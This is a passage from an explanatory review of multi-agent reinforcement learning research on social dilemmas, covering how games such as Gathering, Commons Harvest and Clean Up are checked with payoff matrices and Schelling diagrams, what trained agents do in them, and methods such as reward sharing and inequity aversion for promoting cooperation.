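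*Delay* is a separate setting. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma *intertemporal* if defection is the best policy over any sufficiently short period, while the harm to the group builds up later. Clean Up and Commons Harvest both qualify. In Territory, changing the delay can alter the game a great deal even though the payoffs stay the same. A claimed wall starts giving rewards after 100 steps in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, and after 25 in *Melting Pot 2.0*. With a discount factor of 0.99, a wall that gives rewards forever is worth 1 if they start now, 0.78 if they start in 25 steps and 0.37 if they start in 100. The shorter delay therefore roughly doubles the value of a newly claimed wall.

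Damage may also be *reversible*. Players can clean a polluted river, and red mushrooms can grow again. Damage that counts as permanent, such as an empty patch or a destroyed wall, lasts only until the episode ends and the map resets with the resource intact. Willis and colleagues trained their agents for 9,000 episodes at each stage, so each agent played on thousands of fresh maps.

Changing the number of players usually changes the incentives too, so comparisons between groups of different sizes have to account for this. A lone player cannot keep up with the pollution in the default version of Clean Up, so Willis and colleagues scaled the growth of both apples and pollution to group size to give small groups the same incentives as large ones. In Externality Mushrooms, a green mushroom gives each player a reward of 2/n, where n is the number of players. A lone player gets 2, while two players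 get 1 each, the same reward a player gets for eating a red mushroom.

A player's field of view limits what it can learn about the damage. In Gathering, players see 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. The agents of Hughes and colleagues see a 15-by-15 window. If a tree dies outside the shooter's view, the shooter bears the loss without seeing what caused it.

Players also need to know who did the damage to punish them. With two players this is trivial. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, all players appear in one of two colours, so a victim can't tell from colour alone which of many rivals shot it. Players have more evidence in Allelopathic Harvest, another game in *Melting Pot 2.0*. Its 16 players can replant berry bushes in a colour they prefer, and each takes on the colour it last planted. That colour often stays visible until the player's next act, although eating a berry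 may turn the player white. A zapped player also carries a mark for 50 steps, and a second zap in that time removes the player and takes 10 from its reward. In the orchard, a similar rule could colour any player that had recently killed a tree, and an experimenter could compare behaviour with and without the mark.

### Filling a payoff matrix

Rules that look like a dilemma may not produce one. To check, a researcher needs the returns that cooperating and defecting policies actually earn, and for a game with thousands of possible situations nobody can work these out on paper. Leibo and colleagues estimate them by simulation and put them in an *empirical payoff matrix*, a table like that of the Prisoner's Dilemma but filled with measured returns. For Gathering, they proceed as follows:

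1. They choose a measure of aggression, in this case how often an agent fires its beam, divided by the time during which both players are in the game.
2. They train agents under different conditions. Agents that learn where apples are plentiful and removals short rarely fire, and supply the cooperating policies. Agents that learn where apples are scarce and removals long fire often, and supply the defecting ones.
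3. They draw policies from the two groups, let them play an episode against each other and record what each player earns, which gives estimates of R, P, S and T.
4. They repeat the draws until the averages settle, and then test the four inequalities.

They did this for many combinations of apple scarcity and removal time. Some combinations produced no dilemma, and most of the others produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed arises because a player that removes a peaceful rival has all the apples to itself. Fear arises because two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does. In Wolfpack, a hunting game in the same paper, the procedure yielded all three types of dilemma: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

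The procedure tests policies outside the conditions in which they were learned. For example, the matrix for a field with scarce apples includes cooperators trained where apples were plentiful. The matrix gives the returns of fixed policies under the new conditions, but an agent that kept learning there might abandon either policy.

### Drawing a Schelling diagram

With more players the matrix becomes unmanageable, since seven players with two policies each can combine in 128 ways. If the players are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, which leaves eight cases. A *Schelling diagram*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, uses this simplification. Its two lines show what a player would earn by cooperating and by defecting, given how many of the others cooperate.

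Suppose that each player in the five-player orchard would pick 20 apples in a peaceful episode, and that each defector fires once at a random rival. As before, the shooter gains 3, the victim loses 4, and every player loses 2 because of the dead tree.

| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| A defector earns | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |

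A defector scores 1 more than a cooperator whatever the others do, so selfish players all defect and get 9 each, although they could each have had 20. In the three-player orchard, the defector's line would lie 0.33 below the cooperator's, so there would be no dilemma. The lines can also cross. If defectors score more than cooperators when few others cooperate and less when many do, as in Stag Hunt, universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable. If the lines cross the other way, as in Chicken, the stable outcome is a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

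Hughes and colleagues use the diagram to state three conditions. First, each player must get more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. Second, each player must get more when everyone cooperates than when cooperating among defectors. Third, defection must give a player more than cooperation near the left end of the diagram (fear), near the right end (greed) or both. Willis and colleagues use a definition that also requires the group's total to rise whenever a player switches from defection to cooperation. The orchard meets both definitions, and each such switch adds 11 apples to the total.

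Drawing the lines for a real game requires policies that reliably cooperate or defect. Hughes and colleagues produced these policies by changing the game for some of the agents. In Commons Harvest, they stopped certain agents from picking where few apples remained. In Clean Up, they removed certain agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward to encourage cooperation. Willis and colleagues instead trained defectors that kept all their own reward and cooperators that exchanged reward at the self-interest level. They then ran 225 episodes for every possible number of cooperators, or 1,800 episodes for a seven-player game.

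Commons Harvest and Clean Up passed the checks in both papers. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that the group's total reward rose with every added cooperator, but an individual always got more by defecting.

Such a result has been shown only for the policies that were compared, and the labels can mislead. In the Clean Up test of Willis and colleagues, the "defectors" also cleaned the river, but they tended to start when pollution was higher. For each game, the policies on each side came from a single training run. Forced policies have a different weakness, because an agent that the game prevents from overpicking may behave unlike any agent that has learned restraint. Agreement between the two methods makes it more likely that these games are dilemmas for a wide range of policies.

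### The game that was not a dilemma

Externality Mushrooms is an example of what can go wrong when a game isn't checked. *Melting Pot 2.0* presents it as a social dilemma in which each act affects the other players immediately. Red mushrooms seem to stand for selfishness and green ones for cooperation. Willis and colleagues first noticed a problem when they let the agents exchange rewards. In a social dilemma, giving agents a stake in each other's rewards should raise the group's total, but in this game the total fell slightly.

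They then drew a Schelling diagram. The cooperators were agents that had begun training alone and met the other players gradually. These agents had learned about green mushrooms when each one gave them a larger reward, and they still ate more of them in the full group. The defectors had trained in the full group from the start and ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. The group's total reward was highest with one defector, so the last switch to cooperation lowered it. An individual agent generally earned more with the cooperative policy.

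Green is the better choice even for a selfish agent because of the gain from regrowth. That gain reverses the incentive but arrives many steps later, so the feedback that the designers described as immediate is only part of the effect.

The red-eating agents reduced their own rewards as well as the group's, because they had not learned what green mushrooms were worth. An observer who trusted the design would have wrongly classed them as defectors that gained at the group's expense. The peak in the group's total at one defector would not by itself disqualify the game under the conditions of Hughes and colleagues, which do not restrict the total between full cooperation and full defection. The weak incentive to defect counts against the game under either definition.

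### Measuring what happens to the group

Once a game has passed its check, researchers need to describe what a group of agents does in it. The total reward is not enough, because a group can reach the same total peacefully or violently, and share it equally or not. Perolat and colleagues defined four measures that later work often borrows. For N players, an episode of T steps and a return Rᵢ for player *i*, counted here without discounting, they are:

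- *Efficiency* is the group's total reward per step, (R₁ + … + R_N)/T.
- *Equality* is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. To calculate it, one adds up the differences in return between all ordered pairs of players, divides by 2N times the total return, and subtracts the result from 1.
- *Sustainability* is the average time step at which players receive their rewards.
- *Peace* is the average number of players in the game at any step, that is, N minus the average number that are out because of a tag.

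If one of five players takes 40 apples and the others take 15 each, equality is 0.8. If one player takes everything, equality is 0.2, the minimum for five players (1/N for N players). In an episode of 1,000 steps, steady picking gives a sustainability of about 500, while a group that strips the map at an even rate over the first 200 steps scores about 100. With twelve players in an episode of the same length, 120 tags lasting 25 steps each would lower peace from 12 to 9.

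Each measure leaves something out. Equality is the same whether five players earn one apple each or a hundred each. Sustainability depends on when players eat but not how much, so a group that eats only two apples scores well if it eats them late in the episode. Peace does not count shots that miss, whereas the rate of firing in Gathering does. If the beam only fines players and never removes them from the game, peace stays at its maximum no matter how often they shoot.

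*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds a count for each of its games that indicates how the agents behave. It counts the apples left on the map in Commons Harvest, the river squares cleaned in Clean Up, the coins players collect of their own colour in Coins, and the blue mushrooms eaten in its mushroom game, which reward only the other players. The main score in *Melting Pot 2.0* is the average return of the agents under test when they play alongside agents they have never met. The paper also suggests recording the unfamiliar agents' returns, which would reveal whether the tested agents do well by harming them.

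In a shared-consequence game, an orchard can decline because players shoot trees or because they overpick, and none of the four group measures distinguishes the two. The experimenter would also have to log which player destroyed each tree and what that player lost as a result.

### Faster tools and hidden rules

All these checks take a lot of computing, because each requires trained agents and many episodes. Willis and colleagues repeated every stage of training five times, at 18 million steps a stage, and still cautioned that more runs might have changed their estimates slightly. *SocialJax* speeds up training by rewriting nine environments, mostly taken from *Melting Pot 2.0*, so that both the games and the learning run on graphics processors. Guo and colleagues report training at least 50 times faster than with a standard Melting Pot set-up, on a machine with one such processor.

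The environments differ from the originals in that agents read a grid of numbers instead of an image, all agents see an 11-by-11 square, and the maps are different. Guo and colleagues use Schelling diagrams to check their environments, which include a mushroom game, against the conditions of Hughes and colleagues. Their favourable result need not contradict the failure that Willis and colleagues found, because the map, policies and definition were different. Given these differences, a result from one version should not be assumed to hold in another without a new check.

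In both collections, a game's rules stay the same from one episode to the next, but *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) draws a new map and a new set of hidden rules for each episode. These then stay fixed for five trials of up to 400 steps. The benchmark is built for agents whose moves a large language model chooses after reading a description of the game. The agents keep notes between trials. They can see nearby players act, but they cannot communicate or see one another's scores.

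In OpenCleanup, players have to work out how to clean the river. Waste comes in five hues and three shades, and players must turn dark waste into medium, medium into light and light into water. They collect tools from four kinds of station, and the effect of firing at waste depends on the last two tools they picked up and the order they picked them up in. Seven of the 16 possible pairs do something useful: five each clear light waste of one particular hue, one lightens dark waste and one lightens medium waste. There are 57,657,600 ways to assign these seven effects to the 16 pairs.

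OpenHarvest does not show players how much restraint is worth. Apples come in five colours and pass from unripe to ripe to overripe before they rot. For each colour, one hidden rule assigns the three stages a low, medium or high reward, and another assigns them slow, medium or fast regrowth. There are 60,466,176 combinations, and the stage with the highest reward may also have the slowest regrowth. A tree replaces an eaten apple only while other apples remain nearby, but it replaces a rotted one after a fixed delay regardless, so leaving an apple alone never endangers the patch.

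Guo and colleagues state the conditions for a dilemma separately for each set of rules. There are tens of millions of sets, so researchers can draw Schelling diagrams for only a small sample. The hidden rules also make overpicking harder to interpret, because an agent that strips a patch may not yet have learned how slowly apples of that colour return.

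## What do agents trained by reinforcement learning do in these games?

The earliest results date from 2017, when two overlapping teams, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, trained small neural networks to play Gathering and the apple game that became Commons Harvest. Each agent learned with a *deep Q-network*, which estimates, for every action open to the agent, the return it would get by taking that action now and the best ones afterwards. After each step, training corrects the estimate for the action just taken:

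Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *s* is what the agent sees, *a* its action, *r* its reward, *s′* what it sees next, *a′* its possible next actions and α the size of the correction. The rule includes the agent's own reward but not its rival's. A shot earns no reward, so *r* is 0. But if the shot removes a rival, more apples are left for the agent, and its estimates are higher in that situation. Repeated corrections raise the estimate for the shot, and then for the steps that lined it up.

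### Harm that costs the attacker nothing

In Gathering, a shot cannot reduce the supply of apples. Leibo and colleagues trained two agents together for 40 million steps under many combinations of apple scarcity and time a tagged player spent out of the game. The agents fired more when apples were scarce and when tagged players stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed an agent's rate of firing, the rate almost always rose.

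Both effects follow from how much the shooter gains by removing a rival. A longer removal gives the shooter more time alone with the apples. Scarcity matters because a rival hurts the shooter only by taking apples that the shooter would otherwise have eaten. When apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the rival doesn't reduce the shooter's harvest, so the shooter gains nothing by removing it.

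The team also varied the agents themselves. Agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to later rewards, tagged more. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that an agent must stop picking apples to chase and aim, and collects the extra apples only later. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose that hunting down a rival takes 10 steps, during which the hunter gives up 0.2 apples a step. The rival then stays out for 50 steps, and the hunter picks an extra 0.1 apples a step. In the last two columns, the shot also kills a tree that would have borne 0.1 apples a step forever, shared by ten players.

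| Discount factor | Cost of the hunt | Gain from the removal | Net, no damage | Hunter's share of the dead tree | Net, with damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 0.35 | −0.96 | 0.03 | −0.99 |
| 0.99 | 1.91 | 3.57 | +1.66 | 0.90 | +0.76 |
| 0.999 | 1.99 | 4.83 | +2.84 | 9.90 | −7.06 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent leaves its rival alone because the gain from attacking comes too late to count for much. At 0.99, attacking is worthwhile, and at 0.999 it is even more so if the beam cannot kill trees. If the beam can kill trees, an agent at 0.999 has a strong reason not to fire, but one at 0.99 still attacks. A higher discount factor gives more weight to every delayed effect on the agent's own return. In Gathering, the only large delayed effect of a successful shot is a gain, so foresight alone does not produce restraint. When resources were very abundant, even the agents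 with higher discount factors did not learn to attack.

Agents with the larger of the two network sizes tested also tagged more in Gathering, where aiming is harder to learn than picking. In Wolfpack, the hunting game, cooperating is harder to learn than defecting. Two wolves earn more by catching the prey together, but this takes coordination, while a defecting wolf hunts alone. Agents with larger networks defected less in this game. Greater capacity seems to favour whichever profitable behaviour is harder to learn, so these experiments give no general reason to expect more capable agents to be kinder or more aggressive. The default networks had two hidden layers of only 32 units each, and much larger ones may behave differently.

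Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience tagged each other less in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain that the extra experience helped agents dodge more than it helped them aim. Agents can thus attack less because they have become better at defending themselves, even when what either would gain by attacking has not changed.

### Harm that relieves the resource

In Commons Harvest, removing a rival gives the apples time to recover. Perolat and colleagues first checked that an agent trained with their method could learn restraint. One agent played alone on a map so small that even a player moving at random would sometimes strip it of apples, and it learned to harvest sustainably. The groups played on a larger map, which several agents could easily strip but one agent could not.

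Groups went through three phases on this map, which the paper calls naïvety, tragedy and maturity. During the first phase, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, picked the apples they came across and learned not to use the beam, since they had found no benefit in it. Apples stayed plentiful and the group's total was already close to the highest it would reach, mainly because the agents were still too unskilled to deplete the apples much.

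Then the agents became good at picking apples. Between roughly episode 900 and episode 1,500, they stripped the map faster and faster, until no apples could grow after about step 500 of an episode. Each agent's growing skill at raising its own reward left the group worse off. At the low point, the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

The recovery began when apples were very scarce and agents learned to tag a rival and take the apples it would have eaten. Over further training, they tagged one another even when apples were increasingly plentiful. More players were then out of the game at any moment, so fewer were picking apples and the patches survived the whole episode. Efficiency and sustainability rose back to slightly above their starting levels, while peace kept falling. In a control experiment without the tagging beam, agents frequently exhausted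 the apples before the episode ended.

So the sustainable harvest in the last phase doesn't show that the agents learned to spare the resource. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which studies reputation among agents in the same kind of game, also attributes the result to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. Tagging started where apples were scarcest, which suggests that agents tagged rivals for the immediate gain of taking their apples, and that the patches recovered as a side effect.

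Tagging could also lead to real restraint. In another experiment, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. This agent kept the others out of a small part of the map, harvested sustainably inside it and collected more apples than they did. The other eleven roamed over the rest and depleted it. Because the agent with the beam excluded the others, it bore nearly all the damage from any overpicking in its territory, instead of about a twelfth. It then behaved much like the agent that had the small map to itself.

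Exclusion increased inequality. When all twelve agents had beams, returns were more unequal on maps where the apples lay in walled regions with a single entrance than on maps where the walls had extra entrances or were missing. Regions with a single entrance were easy to defend, so the first agent to learn how to hold a region could take most of the rewards. Learning first gave no such advantage on maps that were hard to defend. The early leader eventually lost its advantage on a map with four similar regions, but kept it where one region was richer than the others.

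Perolat and colleagues also drew Schelling diagrams for agents that could tag and agents that could not. Late in training, an agent did better if it could tag, however many of the others could, so the stable outcome was for all twelve to be taggers. However, the average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers. Removing some agents helped the group by reducing the pressure on the apples, but selfish agents would remove others more than was good for the group. This is a milder dilemma than one in which every attack leaves the group worse off.

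### Harm that damages the resource

The best evidence about agents that share in the damage they cause is on overpicking, not attacks on rivals. Like Hardin's herdsman, a player who takes the last apples in a patch hurts others only by reducing what grows later. Willis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Commons Harvest in five runs, starting each with one player and adding others one at a time.

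An agent playing alone collected the most. Outcomes stayed good in all five runs with two, three or four players, but the total collapsed with five, six or seven. Agents first raised their own rewards by picking more. Once all of them did this, the group quickly ate everything and left nothing to regrow. Willis and colleagues attribute the collapse to the fact that each agent loses less from its own overpicking in a larger group, since its share of the future loss drops from a quarter among four players to a fifth among five.

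That explanation fits how the damage is shared, but adding players changes more than each player's share. In Commons Harvest, unlike Clean Up, the researchers did not scale growth to group size. Seven players therefore pick from the same patches as four, and can empty a patch sooner even if none of them is greedier. Players also have to keep out of one another's way. Even when seven agents split the group's reward equally, together they collected less than one agent could alone, so all seven would have received more if only one had harvested and the others had stayed out of the way.

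A second experiment in the same paper separates these causes better. Willis and colleagues took the collapsed groups of seven and gradually increased the fraction of reward that each agent gave to the others. The group averaged 295 apples an episode when agents kept a third of their own reward, and 540 when they kept 29%, at which point all five runs had recovered. The map and the number of players stayed the same, so crowding did not change, and incentives must account for much of the collapse at seven players.

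They do not obviously explain exactly where it began. For harm that works only through the resource, the formula for the self-interest level reduces to D/(n·g), where D is the group's loss and g is the picker's gain. A level of about 0.31 with seven players implies that D is a little over twice g. If that ratio were fixed, overpicking would already benefit the picker in a group of three, since the picker's share of the loss would be only about 70% of its gain. Yet cooperation held up in groups of three and four.

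One reason may be that the damage from taking an apple depends on how many remain, so no single ratio describes the game. Earlier training also seems to affect how agents respond to the same incentives. The smaller groups contained agents that had already learned to harvest sustainably with fewer players, whereas the groups of seven had to unlearn a habit of stripping the map of apples. In a further test, Willis and colleagues put agents trained alone straight into a group of seven. These agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more of their reward than the estimated level allowed, although they took longer. Agents that kept all of their reward did not learn to cooperate.

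Cooperation can also break down for reasons that have nothing to do with payoffs. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents used a single network. With the payoffs held fixed, cooperation collapsed as the agents took more random actions during training. Splitting the agents into ten groups, each with its own network, reduced the problem. This cause does not explain the result of Willis and colleagues, who gave every agent a separate network, and Weng and Lee's grid had no shared resource. Still, their study is a reason not to assume that every collapse in cooperation is a response to the temptation to defect.

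Selfish agents did respond to damage in Clean Up once it stopped their own food supply. In a recording from one run with seven players, three agents cleaned the river at the start of the episode, then left as soon as there were apples to pick. They went back to cleaning only after waste had built up enough to stop apples from growing. They might not have gone back if the loss had been slower or less visible.

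### The missing comparison

None of these experiments changes only whether an attack damages the resource. Gathering and Commons Harvest differ in their maps, their numbers of players and the way apples grow, so a difference in tagging between them could have many causes. A search of the preprint literature found no experiment that trains agents on two versions of one game that differ only in whether the beam kills trees, though one may exist.

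The nearest approach compares games in which agents bear different amounts of the harm they cause. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, studied how many other agents' rewards should enter an agent's learning signal. In one of their games, the directed dilemma, 20 agents sit in a ring. An agent that takes a high-value action benefits itself and imposes a nuisance on the next two agents round the ring, and none of that nuisance comes back to it directly. Its reward is

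rᵢ = v(aᵢ) − 3 · (the nuisance from the two agents before it),

where v(aᵢ) is the private value of its own action. Agents that learned only from their own rewards ended with a team return of −159. When the learning signal also included the rewards of their immediate neighbours, the team reached +158.

In the other three games, an agent's action also affects its own reward through the same interaction. In local congestion, for example, neighbours that choose the same resource split its value, so an agent that crowds a popular resource also gets less from it. Adding the neighbours' rewards made little difference in these games, and sometimes slightly lowered the return by making the signal noisier. Zhao and Li conclude that including other agents' rewards changes the outcome only when enough of the harm falls outside the agent's own reward.

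This agrees with the idea that selfish learners restrain themselves when enough of the harm returns to them, but it isn't a clean test. The four games differ in their payoffs as well as in how harm is shared, and none has a stock that agents can deplete. Within each game, the researchers changed whose rewards the agent learned from but not the consequences of its actions. The change from −159 to +158 therefore came from making others' rewards count in an agent's learning, which a designer could do without a common resource.

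A clean experiment would need more than one control. If the beam kills trees, apples become scarcer, and results from Gathering suggest that scarcity makes agents tag more. The damage could therefore discourage shooting, because the shooter loses future apples, but also encourage it by making apples scarce. These two effects could cancel out, and the damage would then appear to have no influence. To separate them, an experimenter could add a third version in which trees die as often as in the damaging version, but at times unrelated to anyone's shots. Agents would then face the same scarcity without causing it. If they shot less in the damaging version than in this one, that would show they had learned to avoid the loss.

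### Agents that allow for one another's learning

The agents described so far treat the other players as part of a fixed environment. But the other players are learning too, so what an agent does to them now can change what they do in later episodes. Ignoring this is a serious limitation in a game where one player's restraint is worthless unless others join in. An agent that took this into account might find that restraint earns it more reward, even though its reward function is unchanged.

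Researchers call the general approach *opponent shaping*. The first such method, LOLA, published in 2018, calculated how the agent's own policy would change a co-player's next learning step. Agents using it learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary learners settle on mutual defection. Both outcomes are stable, but players earn much more with mutual tit-for-tat.

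Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed the need to assume how the co-player learns. Their agent's memory spans many episodes, so it can observe how others change between episodes, and training rewards it for its total over all of them. An ordinary learner updates its policy from a batch of games played in parallel. If the batch holds 64 games, an action in one of them shifts the learner's update by only about one part in 64, but the updated policy then affects all 64 games in the next round. The method therefore credits each action with the later rewards from the whole batch. An agent that looked only at its own game would give too much weight to the current episode and miss most of its influence.

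Meulemans and colleagues report that their agents cooperate and earn high returns in standard social dilemmas, including one adapted from the Melting Pot collection in which players must coordinate over many steps. Each agent still pursues only its own reward. It cooperates because it has learned that its behavior shapes how other players behave, and the paper describes the aim of shaping as steering co-players to the agent's own advantage.

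Another method from the same year has a more direct result in a commons game. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from the *advantage* of a move, which is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average from the same position. Ordinary training makes a move more likely in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Their method replaces this with

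A* = A₁ + βγ · (the discounted sum of the agent's advantages so far) · A₂,

where A₂ is the other player's advantage at the present step and β sets the strength of the extra term. Suppose that βγ is 0.5 and the present move gives the other player an advantage of 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the extra term is +1 and the move becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the term is −1 and the move becomes less likely. An agent for whom the game has gone well learns to benefit the other player, and one for whom it has gone badly learns to hurt it.

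In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this method produced a policy close to tit-for-tat. In Coins, the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and with a player that always cooperates, and a player that always defects could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues then applied a version of the method to the open-field map of Commons Harvest and reported better results than any earlier method. Among these methods, this is the strongest evidence that agents can do well in a commons by accounting for how others will respond. It is less clear whether they do so by sparing the apples. The 2017 experiments showed that a high return in this game can come from restraint, from removing rivals, or from both. To tell which, we would need to know the rate of tagging and the state of the patches.

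The method has two limits that matter for shared resources. To estimate A₂, the agent needs the other player's rewards during training, which separately built agents might not disclose. Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes when every player is already at a stable outcome. This is desirable when the outcome is good, but universal defection can also be stable. The term would not help a group leave universal defection once it had settled there exactly, so the method has to guide agents towards cooperation before then.

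Recent work applies these ideas to larger models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapts advantage alignment to train language models, aiming to make them cooperative but hard to exploit. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) train sequence models against a wide variety of co-players without the special learning rule. These models choose each action from a long record of what has happened. An agent cannot know in advance which co-player it will meet, so it learns to work this out during the episode and adjust its play. Weis and colleagues argue that this variety of co-players, combined with ordinary decentralised training, is enough to lead agents to cooperate.

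Strategies like tit-for-tat would face a difficulty in the orchard because a shot fired in retaliation also kills a tree. In a group of five, every player would lose four apples from the damage to the orchard caused by the first shot and the reply, including the three who hadn't fired. An agent that could retaliate another way, such as by blocking a rival's path, would avoid killing a tree, but it would have to learn to choose this slower punishment over the beam.

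## What other ways are there to make an agent bear the harm it does?

A dead tree harms the shooter only by harming everyone else in the orchard too. Researchers have tried four other ways to make an agent bear the harm it causes: making agents share rewards, penalising unequal rewards, linking one agent's internal state to another's, and fining or paying agents for particular actions. None of these requires a harmful act to damage a common resource, although some of the experiments used games that have one.

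### Sharing rewards

Willis and colleagues propose a reward exchange that gives each agent a share of the others' rewards. If a shot makes the victim lose four apples, the shooter loses its share of those four whether or not a tree dies.

To find out how much sharing trained agents need, the researchers started with agents that had learned to play selfishly. They reasoned that if even these agents learned to cooperate, the result would not depend on a lucky start. They then lowered *s*, the fraction of its own reward that each agent keeps, in steps from about 0.77 to one seventh, training the agents further at each step. They took the self-interest level to be the largest *s* at which the group's total was not statistically worse than the best total at any *s*. The table gives the average total over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

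| Fraction kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |

Clean Up improved more gradually than Commons Harvest, and Willis and colleagues place its level slightly lower, between 0.25 and 0.29. That estimate depends on their significance threshold of 0.1, under which the total at 0.29 counted as worse than the best (p = 0.06). With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have been one step higher.

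Neither game required agents to value others' rewards as highly as their own. With seven players and *s* at 0.29, an agent keeps about two and a half times as much of its own apple as it receives from each other agent's. At 0.25, it keeps twice as much.

Sharing also rewards an agent for helping others, which shared damage does not. In a recording of Clean Up made after this training, one agent cleaned the river full-time and picked no apples. Its only reward was its share of what the others picked, so it would have earned nothing under the original rules.

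When Willis and colleagues trained new groups, total reward was highest at the self-interest level rather than when rewards were fully pooled. They suggest that pooling makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions matter, and may let some agents become idle. In Clean Up, one of the five runs became unstable at very low values of *s*.

Players who share too little of their reward for full cooperation can still cooperate partly. In a public goods game with *n* players, contributing is worthwhile for a player if *s*, the share of their reward they keep, is below *k*/*n*, where *k* is the factor by which the fund multiplies the contribution. If five players contribute to a fund that triples the first half of what each can give and multiplies the second half by 1.5, players who keep less than 0.3 of their reward will give everything, and those who keep between 0.3 and 0.6 will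 give half.

Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a proportion of their profits, since quotas leave each nation with a reason to overfish. The nations would have to measure one another's profits and stick to the agreement. In the experiments, the software enforced the exchange, so no agent could cheat.

### Penalising unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues left each agent with its own reward but subtracted a penalty for inequality. They took the formula from a 1999 model of human fairness by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. For player *i* in a group of *N*, with the sums running over the other players,

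Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α term lowers a player's reward when the player is behind the others, and the β term does so when the player is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare the first to envy and the second to guilt, which serve here as convenient names for the two terms.

The formula does not penalize a harm that falls equally on everyone, because such a harm creates no inequality. Suppose that all five players in the orchard are level and one shoots another without killing a tree. The shot puts the shooter 7 apples ahead of the victim and 3 ahead of each of the other three, an average lead of 4. The shot is then worth 3 − 4β to the shooter, and a β above 0.75 deters it. If the shot also kills a tree, everyone, including the bystanders, loses another 2 apples, so the leads and the penalty stay the same. The shot is now worth 1 − 4β, and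 a β above 0.25 is enough to deter it, but only because the shooter's own gain has fallen from 3 apples to 1.

In a game of many steps, players earn their apples at different moments, so comparing rewards step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running totals that fade with time:

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t),

where λ helps to set how fast the total fades. The agents could see everyone's totals. Since the penalty applies at every step, a lead goes on costing the leader until it fades. If γλ were 0.95, for example, a lead of one apple would count 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 times over. This is how a small β can have a large effect, and the researchers got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

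In Clean Up, guilt (the β term) improved cooperation. When all five agents in a group had it, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned a high return. Envy did not improve cooperation in that game. In Commons Harvest, giving all five agents guilt helped a little, but envy in one of the five was enough to keep the harvest sustainable.

The envious agent achieved this by fining the others. In this version, using the beam takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, so a selfish agent gains nothing immediate by using it. But with α at 5 in a group of five, each apple of one rival's lead lowers an agent's reward by 1.25. By the one-step formula, an agent that is level with three others and four apples behind the fifth gets slightly more reward if it fines the leader, even though it loses 1 and falls one apple behind the other three.

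Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to what cooperation requires in each. In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because that produces apples for others to eat. In Commons Harvest, cooperating means leaving apples alone, and the guilt penalty fluctuates too much with the layout of the apples to teach this well. A fine, by contrast, penalizes an agent as soon as it overpicks. The benefit vanished when the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Clean Up or the envy signal in Commons Harvest. Prompt penalties thus avoid a weakness of shared damage, which may arrive too late for an agent to connect it with what it did.

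These methods also have serious drawbacks. Each successful fine loses the group the equivalent of 51 apples, and fines used up a very large share of what the agents in Commons Harvest gained. Guilt avoids that waste, but it works only if a large majority of agents have it, because agents without it can exploit those with it. Envy can also motivate harm. In a small test game, one player starts with half as many apples as the other and can press a button that removes the other's remaining apples without giving any to anyone. Envious agents pressed the button, while selfish agents did not.

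### Coupling internal states

The food-sharing experiment by Yoshida and Man found that a Possessor fed a hungry Partner only if the Partner's shortfall counted as its own. The agents in that study have a *drive*, D, which measures how far their energy is from its target, and they earn reward for reducing it:

r = β · (D before − D after),

where β is now just a scaling constant. Coupling replaces the Possessor's drive with D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 · D(Partner).

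In the food-sharing game, the drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. A well-fed Possessor that passes food instead of eating it has a 10% risk of dropping to low energy, an expected loss of 0.29 if β is 1. Passing food to a low-energy Partner restores the Partner's energy, which is worth 1.47 to a coupled Possessor and nothing to an uncoupled one.

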